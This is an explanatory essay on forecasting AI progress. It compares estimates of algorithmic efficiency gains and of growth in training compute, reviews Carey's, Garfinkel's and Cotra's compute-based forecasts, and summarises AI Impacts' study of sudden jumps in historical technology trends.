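OpenAI measures algorithmic efficiency by the training compute (the total number of operations) needed to reach a given level of performance. Researchers compare how much compute the first system needed to reach that level with how much later systems needed. If one network takes 10^18 operations to reach some score and another takes 10^17 two years later, efficiency has risen tenfold.

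Counting operations leaves out savings from cheaper chips, which a measure in dollars would include. In one contest, the cost of training a network to recognize images at a set accuracy fell from $2,323 to $12.60 in less than a year. The number of operations needed for the same accuracy fell only about tenfold in four years. The rest of the saving came from newer chips, cheaper cloud computing and programs that used more of the chips' capacity.

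Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, then at OpenAI, made the first well-known measurement of this kind in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. Their target was the accuracy of AlexNet, which Hinton's team used to win the 2012 image recognition contest. AlexNet included the right label among its five best guesses for 79.1% of the images. They trained later networks, mostly from public code, and counted the operations each one needed to match AlexNet's accuracy.

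| Network | Date | Operations to match AlexNet (× 10^15) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | June 2012 | 268 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 61 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet | April 2017 | 24 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet | July 2017 | 13 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 10 | 25 |
| EfficientNet | May 2019 | 6 | 44 |

The compute required halved every 16 months, which is a tenfold fall every 4.4 years. Moore's law, the rule that chips double in density every two years, would have given an 11-fold gain over the same seven years. EfficientNet's advantage over AlexNet came mostly from needing 22 times fewer passes through the training images. Each pass also took half as many operations.

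The 44-fold figure depends on training details. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes, and stopping there would have reduced the gain to 30-fold. Changing how quickly the later networks adjusted their weights often made them look two to four times more efficient. For a higher accuracy target, OpenAI reports a tenfold gain between 2015 and 2019, but the compute figures beside it (17 units falling to 0.75) work out to a 23-fold gain.

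Hernandez and Brown thought they had probably underestimated progress overall. Translation between English and French had become 61 times more efficient in three years. Their method also measures progress only after a network has reached the target, so it leaves out the advance made by AlexNet itself. Earlier methods might have needed an enormous amount of computing to match AlexNet, if they could have matched it at all.

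### Fitting a trend to many models

The choice of target can largely determine how important algorithms seem. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) explained in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* that an easy target makes algorithms look unimportant, because an old network can reach it with a bit more compute. With a hard target, algorithms seem to explain almost everything, because the old network might never reach it.

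They instead fitted a statistical model to the results of many networks and found that better algorithms halved the compute needed for image recognition every nine months. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* gives their rate as a gain of 2.5 times a year (0.4 orders of magnitude), with an 80% interval of 1.8 to 6 times (0.244 to 0.775 orders of magnitude).

Researchers at Epoch AI and MIT applied the same approach to language models in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for 231 models published between 2012 and 2023, all tested on how well they predicted the next word in standard collections of text. They started from a known relationship between a model's error and its size:

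error = A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants. The researchers assumed that each year of algorithmic progress had the same effect as multiplying N and D by fixed factors, and looked for the factors that best fitted the data. They tried about 90 versions of the model and checked how well each predicted results they had held back.

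In the researchers' preferred version, the compute needed for a given error halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold improvement each year, which people usually round to 3. Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, the trend implies a gain of about 22,000-fold. The researchers cautioned that their data did not directly show a gain that large. They also could not separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better training text, since either would reduce the amount of text a model needs.

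Their model also assumes that every laboratory has equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill objected that this is false and could bias the result substantially in either direction. Anson Ho, one of the study's lead authors, conceded in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower than the paper estimated. He also reported a wider 95% interval of 1.5 to 64 times a year, recalculated with updated data.

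### From three times a year to sixty

Newer studies use scores on tests of ability, or benchmarks, instead of next-word prediction. The difficulty is that models soon get nearly everything right on a given benchmark, so no single one covers many years. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. They assumed that a model's score depends on the gap between its capability, C, and the benchmark's difficulty, D:

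score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

The constant a describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If a is 1, a model one unit more capable scores 73%. Many models have been tested on several benchmarks, and these overlaps make it possible to compare models that were never tested on the same one. Combining this scale with estimates of training compute gave an estimated efficiency gain of about 6 times a year, with intervals running from 2 to 50 times for different families of models. Two other ways of analysing the data gave 10 and 20 times.

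MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest figures. It covers models from 2023 to 2025 and uses Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a combined benchmark score. For each level of the index, the author found the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them, and fitted a line through them. The median line implies a 16-fold gain a year. An average weighted toward the levels the author trusted more implies a 60-fold gain.

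| Source | Performance measured | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* | Image recognition | 2.5 times | 1.8 to 6 (80%) |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Next-word prediction | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 (95%, recalculated) |
| Ho and colleagues | 38 benchmarks | 6 times | 2 to 50 (95%, across model families) |
| MIRI, trend | Intelligence Index | 16 or 60 times | Not given |
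| MIRI, author's expectation for the next year | Catch-up progress | 20 times | 2 to 200 (80%) |
| Epoch AI, Ho's best guess | All training | 10 times | 2 to 50 (80%) |

The estimates differ partly because the studies count different things. The 3-fold estimate covers only pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. The newer estimates include some of the gains from post-training, in which developers train the model further, for example to reason through a problem before answering. Epoch AI credits early reasoning models with roughly a tenfold efficiency gain on some science and mathematics benchmarks. But public data on the compute used for post-training is scarce, so none of the studies measures these gains properly.

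MIRI's figure is for catch-up progress, meaning how much less compute later developers need to match an existing model. They can often do this by distillation, which trains a small model on the output of a larger one. In an early example, DistilBERT kept 97% of the abilities of the language model BERT with 3% of its training compute. That 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT itself, which DistilBERT's training depended on. Distillation therefore greatly reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing abilities, but it does little to help a laboratory build something more capable than any existing model.

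Benchmarks can also exaggerate progress if developers tune newer models to do well on them. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gave this as one reason to think the estimate is too high. And the lines often rest on very few models. Ho points out that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. A line through those two points implies an implausible gain of 5^12, or about 240 million times, per year.

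Agreement between estimates can also mislead. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates that imply halving times of six to eight months and argues that they measure different things. One is the 3-fold figure for pre-training. Another is a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, of about fourfold a year. The third, from *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), concerns the cost of running models instead of training them. They found that the price of a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, or about 3 after they removed the effects of cheaper hardware and competition between sellers.

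A direct comparison supports the lower end of the range. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does substantially better on a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI uses the relationship between compute and scores on that test to estimate a gain of 2 to 5 times a year. This estimate relies on only one pair of models, but it does not depend on fitting a trend line to a handful of record-holders.

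### Gains that appear only at large scale

Ho himself found the fast estimates hard to reconcile with the changes developers had made. If efficiency improved tenfold each year, the language model DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet the two models' designs are not very different.

One possible explanation is that a few changes help much more when the training run is large. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small networks with and without the main innovations of the period. They compared the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the older LSTM, which reads text one word at a time. At the smallest scale they considered, all the innovations they tested together made training only 7.9 times more efficient.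 Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times, so the gains partly overlapped.

The transformer's advantage grew as the networks got better. To reach a modest level of performance, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer, and to reach a higher one it needed 29 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues fitted a curve to each design, in which the part of the error that training can remove falls as a power of the compute, C:

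transformer: error = 86.2 × C^−0.093

LSTM: error = 39.7 × C^−0.067

The transformer's error falls faster as compute grows. To reach the same error, an LSTM needs compute proportional to the transformer's compute raised to the power 0.093/0.067, or 1.39. Each tenfold increase in the transformer's training compute therefore multiplies its compute advantage over the LSTM by 10^0.39, or about 2.4.

Extending these curves to the training runs of 2023 gives a total gain of about 3,360-fold since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year. The move to transformers accounts for a factor of 352, and a better way of dividing compute between a larger model and more training text accounts for another factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes make up 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. For a training run of 10^16 operations, the total gain would be only about 20-fold.

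This also makes the speed of progress depend on which model is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of ever-larger transformers with one later improvement. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs rises by 63% a year, just because the training runs grow. But they are always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so the rate of progress against that baseline is zero.

The extrapolation is long. Ho noted that in an earlier version of the paper, the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations but the conclusions extended to 10^23. Increasing or decreasing the difference between the two exponents by a quarter can change the 3,360-fold total to as little as 485-fold or as much as 35,860-fold, even if the curves still match the measured results at 10^16 operations. In every case, though, the two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain.

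Other evidence supports the same conclusion. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an experiment in which Andrej Karpathy gave a small image transformer only as much compute as a network from 1989 had used, and it performed poorly. A University of Chicago team, writing in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, reviewed past advances and concluded that the largest ones needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. All this resembles Hanson's suggestion that some algorithms are worth using only on large problems.

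### Better algorithms or better data?

The other explanation for the fast estimates is training data. Millidge (2025) argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that developers had gained most from replacing raw web pages with carefully filtered and often artificial text. He saw some signs that algorithms had recently begun to contribute more.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) tested the idea by combining public training methods from different years with public text collections from different years. Patel and Han trained models using up to 10^19 operations and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Between 2019 and 2025, better data made training 12 times more efficient and better methods made it 3.7 times more efficient.

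Changing both together gave a gain of 1.57 times a year, or 15-fold over the six years. That is far less than the 44-fold gain expected from multiplying 12 by 3.7, and not much more than the gain from the data alone. Patel and Han offered several reasons why their yearly rate is below the usual 3-fold estimate, including the small size of their models. Small models may also benefit more from clean data, because they have less room to store what they learn. Some of the changes in method were meant to keep very large training runs stable, so an experiment at this scale shows little of their benefit.

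A forecaster may not care whether the gain came from data or algorithms, since both reduce the compute needed. But most of Grace's domains had no equivalent of training data, so a SAT solver could not have benefited from part of what researchers now call algorithmic progress in neural networks.

### Chip prices or total compute?

Comparing progress in algorithms with progress in hardware requires a logarithmic scale, because the gains multiply. On that scale, a ninefold gain counts as twice as much progress as a threefold gain, because 3 × 3 = 9.

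In Hernandez and Brown's figures, the answer depends heavily on how hardware progress is measured. The 44-fold algorithmic gain is 1.64 orders of magnitude and the 11-fold gain from Moore's law is 1.04, so algorithms contributed 158% as much as Moore's law. But developers were also spending far more on training. The compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, while algorithms improved 25-fold, so by that measure algorithms contributed only 26% as much as hardware.

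Both comparisons in the table use more recent hardware trends. They assume that computing per dollar improves 40% a year (0.15 orders of magnitude), which is close to recent measurements for AI chips. They also assume that training compute grows fivefold a year (0.70 orders of magnitude), the upper end of the four-to-fivefold estimate that Gundlach and colleagues cite for leading models.

| Algorithmic gain per year | Orders of magnitude per year | Share of the gain from cheaper chips | Share of the growth in training compute |
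|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57 times (Patel and Han's small models) | 0.20 | 130% | 30% |
| 2.1 times (Gundlach and colleagues) | 0.32 | 210% | 50% |
| 3 times (next-word prediction) | 0.48 | 320% | 70% |
| 6 times (38 benchmarks) | 0.78 | 520% | 110% |
| 16 times (catch-up, median) | 1.20 | 800% | 170% |
| 60 times (catch-up, weighted) | 1.78 | 1,190% | 250% |

Grace's range of 50 to 100% is too low in every row, and usually far too low, when algorithmic progress is compared with gains from cheaper chips. Even if chips had kept improving tenfold every four years, the 3-fold estimate would still exceed her range, with algorithms contributing 190% as much as chips. Her range fits the estimates from 2.1 to 6 times a year rather well when the comparison is with growth in training compute. The higher catch-up figures exceed it, but they partly measure copying from larger models. *Algorithmic progress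 in language models* allows the same comparison within a single period, in which compute grew about a million-fold and algorithms gained 22,000-fold, so algorithms contributed 72% as much as compute.

Grace's method corresponds to the comparison with cheaper chips. Hernandez and Brown write that, for chess and Go, she credited software with any improvement that Moore's law did not explain. The distinction between cheaper chips and total compute probably mattered little in domains such as factoring, where budgets seem to have been fairly steady. For neural networks the two measures diverged, and the good fit with total compute is partly luck.

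This matters to anyone who used her figure together with hardware prices. Suppose again that AI needs a thousand times more computing than anyone can afford, and computing per dollar improves 40% a year. With constant spending and no algorithmic progress, closing the gap takes 20 years. Adding algorithmic progress at 50 to 100% of the hardware rate shortens this to between 10 and 13 years. If algorithms instead improve threefold a year, it takes less than five years.

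But if Gundlach and colleagues are right, a threefold gain each year is least believable when spending is constant. They estimate that for a training run of 10^16 operations, algorithms improved about 20-fold over roughly a decade in which Moore's law would have given a 32-fold improvement. On a log scale, that is 86% as much progress, well inside Grace's range. Her figure may therefore have held up for researchers whose training runs stayed small, while the largest developers got much more out of the same ideas by training with far more compute.

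## What did rising spending on training do to the forecasts?

AI Impacts' early hardware estimates all gave the price of running a machine with the computing power of a brain for an hour. The estimates in Grace's April 2015 post ranged from $3 an hour to $1 trillion an hour, and those on AI Impacts' summary page from $2 an hour to $700 billion an hour. But developers have to train a neural network before they can use it, and training takes far more computation than an hour of use.

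Suppose a machine needs 10^15 FLOPS to match a brain and learns as efficiently as a person, so that training it takes as many operations as a brain performs in a billion seconds, or about 32 years. At Grace's 2015 price, the machine would have cost $100 an hour to run and about $28 million to train.

The omission matters because most of the leading AI systems since 2012 have been neural networks, which cost a lot to train. It does not matter for a program that people write by hand, which needs no training run, or for an emulation copied from an adult brain, which has already done its learning.

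Grace included "how much anyone is likely to pay" in her list of things to find out. She had in mind the hardware to run a brain, whose cost has to compete with a worker's wage. Wages do not limit spending on training in the same way, because a developer can train a model once and run many copies. If training costs $1 billion and each copy works 2,000 hours, training adds $50 to the cost of each hour with 10,000 copies, and $5 with 100,000.

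### Ten times more computing every year

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) showed that the amount of computing used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown roughly tenfold a year. The total increase was more than 300,000-fold. Doubling every two years would have given a sevenfold increase.

OpenAI's researchers, who thanked Grace for her help, counted a network's operations directly when they knew enough about its design. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by their speed and the training time, usually assuming that graphics chips ran at a third of their peak speed. For AlexNet, which trained for five or six days on two graphics chips, the two methods agreed to within 10%. The researchers aimed only to be right within a factor of two or three, and an error of that size hardly matters in a trend this steep.

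Better chips explained part of the growth, but it came mainly from researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. Most results from 2012 to 2014 used one to eight graphics chips, while large-scale results from 2014 to 2016 used 10 to 100. The biggest runs of 2018 used hardware that cost only a few million dollars to buy, so OpenAI thought the trend could continue for several more years.

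OpenAI later added systems going back to 1959 and found that training compute had doubled about every two years until 2012. A forecaster who assumed that training compute would follow Moore's law would have been roughly right for half a century. The faster growth that followed had lasted only three years when Grace published her dates in 2015.

### When would the money run out?

In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, a guest post for AI Impacts, Carey (2018) used its price data to work out how long anyone could afford the rising spending on training. He started from AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, built by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. He put its cost at about $10 million, including preliminary runs. DeepMind's head had said that the hardware cost up to $35 million, but other projects used it too. Renting the same computing from Google would also have cost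 about $35 million, and Carey guessed that Google itself paid a tenth of that.

He assumed that the most a government might spend on one experiment was 1% of American GDP ($200 billion), about the share that went to the Manhattan Project. For a company, he assumed a maximum of $20 billion, roughly what Amazon and Google each spent on research and development in a year.

Carey used a doubling time of 3.5 months, which is a tenfold increase every 0.97 years, or 1.03 orders of magnitude a year. Cheaper chips offset a little of this. AI Impacts' price trends, a tenfold fall every 12 years or every 4, are worth 0.08 or 0.25 orders of magnitude a year. The cost of the largest run therefore grows each year by:

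1.03 − 0.08 = 0.95 orders of magnitude, if prices fall slowly

1.03 − 0.25 = 0.78 orders of magnitude, if prices fall fast

| Ceiling | Growth from $10 million | Years, if prices fall slowly | Years, if prices fall fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company, $20 billion | 3.3 orders of magnitude | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| US government, $200 billion | 4.3 orders of magnitude | 4.5 | 5.5 |

Carey's published figures are slightly longer, at 3.5 to 4.5 years for a company and 5 to 6 for the government. This is because he used 0.97 as the number of tenfold increases per year, when it is the number of years each increase takes. He added three or four years in case specialized chips made computing another thousand times cheaper, which gave an outer limit of about ten years. The trend could continue much longer only if the economy grew tenfold or more every year.

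The choice between a 4-year and a 12-year price trend moved some of Grace's dates by decades, but it changes Carey's answer by a year at most. When budgets grow this fast, chip prices have little effect on how much computing the largest runs use.

Carey also used the brain estimates to compare training runs with the computation a brain performs in its first 18 years. At 10^18 FLOPS, the middle of the estimates AI Impacts had collected, that is about 6 × 10^26 operations, or 3,500 times what AlphaGo Zero used. He expected the largest runs to reach that amount within 3.5 years if the trend held. On Moravec's much lower estimate of the brain, AlphaGo Zero had already used nine times as much computation as a brain performs in those 18 years.

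AI programs tend to learn more slowly than people, so Carey also considered a target that requires more computation. AlphaGo Zero played about 2.5 million games before it became superhuman, which would take 285 years at an hour a game. Simulating a brain for that long takes 16 times as much computation as simulating it for 18 years, but on OpenAI's trend, reaching the higher target would take only 14 months longer. Simulating the evolution of the brain would still be out of reach for decades.

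### Garfinkel's pessimistic reading

Training compute was doubling more than five times as fast as Moore's law, which naturally suggested that huge advances would come soon, and the forum post *On AI and Compute* at first drew that conclusion. Garfinkel argued in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, another guest post for AI Impacts, that the same data could easily support the opposite conclusion. If people had underestimated how fast compute was growing, then they had overestimated how much progress each increase produced and how long the growth could last.

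Suppose AI improved by 10 points on some scale over five years. Someone who thought computing had grown sevenfold in that time would conclude that each tenfold increase added about 12 points. If computing actually grew 300,000-fold, each tenfold increase added less than two. Once budgets stop rising, and computing grows only because chip prices fall tenfold every four years, AI would improve by just over two points in the next five years.

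Garfinkel saw this as roughly the default reading. In drug development, for example, people worry when research budgets rise rapidly and output stays steady. He accepted that AI might be different if a certain amount of computing, perhaps the brain's, were nearly enough to train very capable systems, and if developers would reach that amount before the money ran out. OpenAI's data would then mean that they would reach it somewhat sooner, perhaps in five years instead of ten. But he found it very difficult to make every step of that argument convincing. He also noted that the data covered only the richest projects, so it is weak evidence about future progress if what matters is the computing available to a typical talented researcher.

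### What happened next

OpenAI's trend ended well before anyone reached Carey's ceilings. AlphaGo Zero used about 1.6 × 10^23 operations in 2017. The largest run of 2019, for DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaStar, used about 10^23, according to Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review of Cotra's forecast, gives about the same figure for GPT-3 in 2020. If the trend had continued, the largest run of 2020 would have used several hundred times as many operations as AlphaGo Zero. AlphaGo Zero may have been unusually large for its time, which would have made a trend that ended there look too steep.

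Growth then slowed but remained fast. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) cites an estimate by Epoch AI that the compute used to train leading models grows 4.5-fold a year, or doubles every five and a half months. Astral Codex Ten, also using Epoch AI's data, gives 3.6-fold. Starting from 10^23 operations in 2020, these rates imply training runs of roughly 6 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 operations in 2025. Training runs would reach the compute of Carey's 18-year childhood in about 2026 or 2027, instead of by early 2022.

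Epoch AI (2026) reports that AI companies are building individual data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars, as much as Carey thought a company could spend on one experiment. But each data centre serves many experiments and customers. If a $20 billion data centre lasts four years and is used for a training run for three months, that run's share of the cost is $1.25 billion. By that measure, companies may still be spending far less on one experiment than Carey thought they could.

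AI developers could run short of chips before money. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts recent growth in computing capacity at 2.6-fold in a year. If the largest training run kept growing 4.5-fold a year while capacity grew 2.6-fold, its share of that capacity would rise tenfold in a little over four years.

Garfinkel was right that the growth OpenAI reported could not last, but his worry about poor returns has proved less accurate. AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3 used similar amounts of computation, but AlphaGo Zero could only play Go, while GPT-3's different kind of training let it attempt almost any task involving text. Larger training runs also helped within language models, where Epoch AI estimates that increases in scale produced about two-thirds of the improvement over a decade.

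### Cheaper chips or larger budgets?

Computing per dollar has recently improved by around 40% a year. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, chip prices leave a 3.2-fold annual increase unexplained (4.5 divided by 1.4). The table extends both rates over five years, and its shares are calculated from orders of magnitude.

| | One year | Five years | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper computing | 1.4-fold | 5.4-fold | 22% |
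| Larger budgets | 3.2-fold | 340-fold | 78% |
| Training compute | 4.5-fold | 1,800-fold | 100% |

The second row includes longer training runs, which cost more because they use the chips for longer. It also includes any gains from keeping chips busier, so it slightly overstates the growth in spending. By the same calculation, using AI Impacts' two price trends, cheaper computing accounts for only 8 to 23% of the growth in the five years or so before AlphaGo Zero.

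AI Impacts had focused most of its hardware research on falling chip prices, the smaller of these two factors. With constant budgets, cheaper chips would take 20 years to close the thousandfold gap in the earlier example, but the gap would close in less than five if budgets also rose 3.2-fold a year.

Budgets can't rise like that for long. If the largest run costs $1 billion now and nobody will pay more than $300 billion, spending reaches its limit in about five years. After that, a tenfold increase in training compute takes seven years instead of 18 months. A forecaster who thinks AI is limited mainly by training compute should therefore put much of the probability on the years when spending is still rising.

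### From running a brain to training one

Cotra's report for Open Philanthropy used the brain to estimate the size of the model that developers would have to train. She was forecasting transformative AI, or TAI, which she associated with a jump in world economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%. She calculated the training requirement as:

training operations = F × H × N

F is the number of operations the model performs per second of experience, at the speed a person would have that experience. H is the length of each training example in seconds, and N is the number of examples. N grows with the number of parameters, because larger models need more data.

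For F, Cotra started from Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOPS and raised it to 10^16 because she judged that the neural networks of 2020 were less efficient than the brain. A network of that size would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. Her median estimates of the computation needed to train it ranged from about 10^31 to 10^38 operations, depending on H.

Training a model costs far more than running it. In one of her examples, Cotra priced 2.7 × 10^23 operations at $2.25 million. At that rate, a model running at 10^16 FLOPS would have cost $300 an hour in 2020, while even the low estimate for training it is about $80 trillion. A forecaster who looked only at the running cost would have thought such a model was nearly affordable.

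Cotra also considered the possibility that a machine could learn about as efficiently as a person, which would require much less computation. A brain performing 10^15 operations per second for a billion seconds does 10^24 operations. She multiplied this by about a thousand, partly because existing AI systems needed far more experience than people. GPT-3 had read as much text as a person could in about 100 lifetimes, and AlphaStar had played for the equivalent of 10,000 lifetimes. Her result of about 10^27 is close to Carey's 6 × 10^26, but he assumed that the brain computes a thousand times faster and made no adjustment for machines learning more slowly than people.

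She doubted this estimate and gave it a weight of only 5%, according to the French AI safety centre CeSIA. If it were right, there was a substantial chance that a training run no bigger than AlphaStar's could already have produced transformative AI, and a large chance that one costing $30 million to $1 billion could. Several companies could have paid that much, but none had produced transformative AI. Grace had made the same argument about passing the hardware threshold without incident.

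Cotra then estimated when developers could afford the training, given falling prices, better algorithms and rising budgets. *Draft report on AI timelines* gives her spending limit as 1% of the largest country's GDP, the same share Carey had used. *Biological Anchors* reports that her forecast gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052.

This approach fixed the main flaw in the 2015 calculations by including the cost of training and allowing for growing budgets. It still relied on estimates of the brain's computation, so it did not address Yudkowsky's objection that brains and computers may use computation in completely different ways.

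### How long is a training example?

The new method also required a guess about H, which Cotra called the effective horizon length and considered her biggest source of uncertainty. It is roughly how much experience a model needs before its performance can be judged. This takes almost no time for a model that predicts the next word, but might take years for one that learns to run a company. Cotra considered anything from one second to several years plausible, and this range accounts for most of the seven orders of magnitude between her estimates. Carlsmith's central range for the brain covers only four orders of magnitude.

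She expected models trained on short examples to do much useful work, such as customer service and routine programming, and thought they could automate or greatly speed up more than 5% of paid work. But evolution could select for some human abilities, such as learning efficiently, only by their effects over a whole generation. If developers have to find those abilities in a similar way, each training example might need to last years.

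Astral Codex Ten argues that recent evidence narrows the range. The post rules out a horizon of seconds because AI systems can now complete tasks that take people hours, and it considers a horizon of years unlikely because people can usually divide long projects into shorter ones. But the length of the tasks a model can complete is different from the length of the examples it learned from. If a model that learned mostly by predicting the next word can do hours of work, short examples may be more useful than Cotra feared.

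### Where the forecast went wrong

Astral Codex Ten found that Cotra had been close on spending and the price of computing, but far too low on algorithms. She expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, while Epoch AI's data shows them improving threefold a year. Growth in "effective compute", which is the growth in training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithms, was 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold she had expected. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three-quarters of the difference.

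Grace's work on algorithms played a small part in this. Cotra relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's study of image recognition and chose not to examine Grace's 2013 report in detail, because it mostly predated deep learning. Christiano told her that Grace's results were consistent with a halving of the computing needed for a task every 13 to 36 months. An improvement of 30% a year halves it every 32 months, close to the slow end of that range. Cotra chose a cautious rate because she thought progress on narrow benchmarks would overstate progress towards transformative AI. She also said she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model.

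The table shows how much the growth rate affects the year when effective compute would reach each requirement. It starts from a training run of 10^23 operations in 2020.

| Training operations needed with 2020 methods | Growth of 3.6-fold a year | Growth of 10.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27 (a human lifetime, raised a thousandfold) | 2027 | 2024 |
| 10^31 (low estimate for a neural network) | 2034 | 2028 |
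| 10^38 (high estimate for a neural network) | 2047 | 2035 |

These dates assume that growth never slows, so the later ones are too early. To reach 10^38 by 2035, budgets would have to grow about a million-fold from their 2020 level, far beyond Cotra's limit on spending. Still, when growth is faster, uncertainty about the requirement makes less difference to the date. Her low and high estimates differ by seven orders of magnitude, which puts their dates 13 years apart at the slower rate and seven years apart at the faster one.

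The researcher Tom Davidson later extended Cotra's model to account for AI speeding up its own development, which moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. According to Astral Codex Ten, John Crox then recalculated Davidson's version with Epoch AI's measurements and got 2030.

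## Does technological progress come in jumps?

Grace, Carey and Cotra got their dates by extending trends in prices, spending or algorithms. That method works only if progress usually stays close to its trend. If AI suddenly advanced by several decades' worth of ordinary progress, such dates would be far too late. AI Impacts therefore studied how often other technologies had made sudden advances, which it called discontinuities. It thought a discontinuity in AI would be more likely to shift power and to be dangerous. Researchers who expected one should ask how to prepare or get warning, rather than when current trends will reach human level.

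AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in April 2020) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, including the height of buildings and the power of particle accelerators.

### Measuring a jump in years

The staff collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced in a jump. Some came from questions they posted on Facebook and Quora, and others from a bounty that paid $50 to $500 for a strong example, according to Discover magazine. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains that they also searched Google Images for graphs that looked abrupt. They then looked for historical data on some natural measure of progress in each area. They left about fifty of the suggestions unexamined or unfinished.

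They measured each jump by how many years of earlier progress it equalled:

jump = (progress since the last record / earlier progress per year) − years since the last record

Superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance when they are cold enough, are a simple example of a jump. The highest temperature at which any known material superconducted had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year. It was around 30 kelvin in 1986, and a new material raised it to over 90 in 1987. AI Impacts calculated from more exact figures that this put the record 140 years ahead of the earlier trend.

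AI Impacts found 88 jumps equal to more than ten years of progress, including 39 equal to more than a hundred. Twenty of the 38 trends had at least one jump, and 15 had a jump of more than a hundred years. But the data before a jump was often too sparse or erratic to show a clear trend, so a researcher judged whether each jump departed from an established one. AI Impacts called the 20 jumps that did "robust", and 14 of them were jumps of more than a hundred years. Ten events produced these 14 jumps, because one event can affect several trends.

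The number of jumps also depends on the assumed shape of the trend. The staff normally extended a straight line or an exponential curve. Two measures of the size of Royal Navy warships account for 17 of the 88 jumps, and all 17 disappear if the trend is treated as a hyperbola, which climbs ever more steeply.

### Nuclear weapons

An explosive's relative effectiveness is the weight of TNT that would do the same job as one unit of its own weight. As Grace explained in *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), it rose from about 0.5 to 2 over roughly a thousand years, and then reached about 4,500 with the first nuclear weapons in 1945. If progress is exponential, the old trend was a fourfold gain every thousand years. The bomb was 2,250 times as effective as the best earlier explosive, so the jump is:

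1,000 × log(2,250) / log(4) = 5,600 years

AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* gives a jump of about 7,000 years, using more exact data. With a linear trend, the same rounded figures give about 3 million years. The jump is clearly not ordinary progress on either assumption, but the number of years is not very meaningful.

Nuclear weapons did not clearly make explosions cheaper. In 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. Building one more nuclear bomb in 1946 cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, and the average was $111,000 when the cost of the Manhattan Project was spread over the bombs made by then. The comparison is rough because the TNT price leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb. AI Impacts thought theories of continuous progress predict steady improvement much more strongly for cost than for power per weight.

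In *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, Grace (2015) pointed out that Yudkowsky and others have compared AI to nuclear weapons because of the chain reaction, in which a single nuclear pile goes quickly from almost inert to extremely reactive. The jump in explosive power that nuclear weapons brought seems to come instead from the huge gap between chemical and nuclear energy.

### The ten large jumps

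| Event | What improved | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| The steamship Great Eastern | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 |
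| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | Length of a bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Superconducting temperature | 140 |

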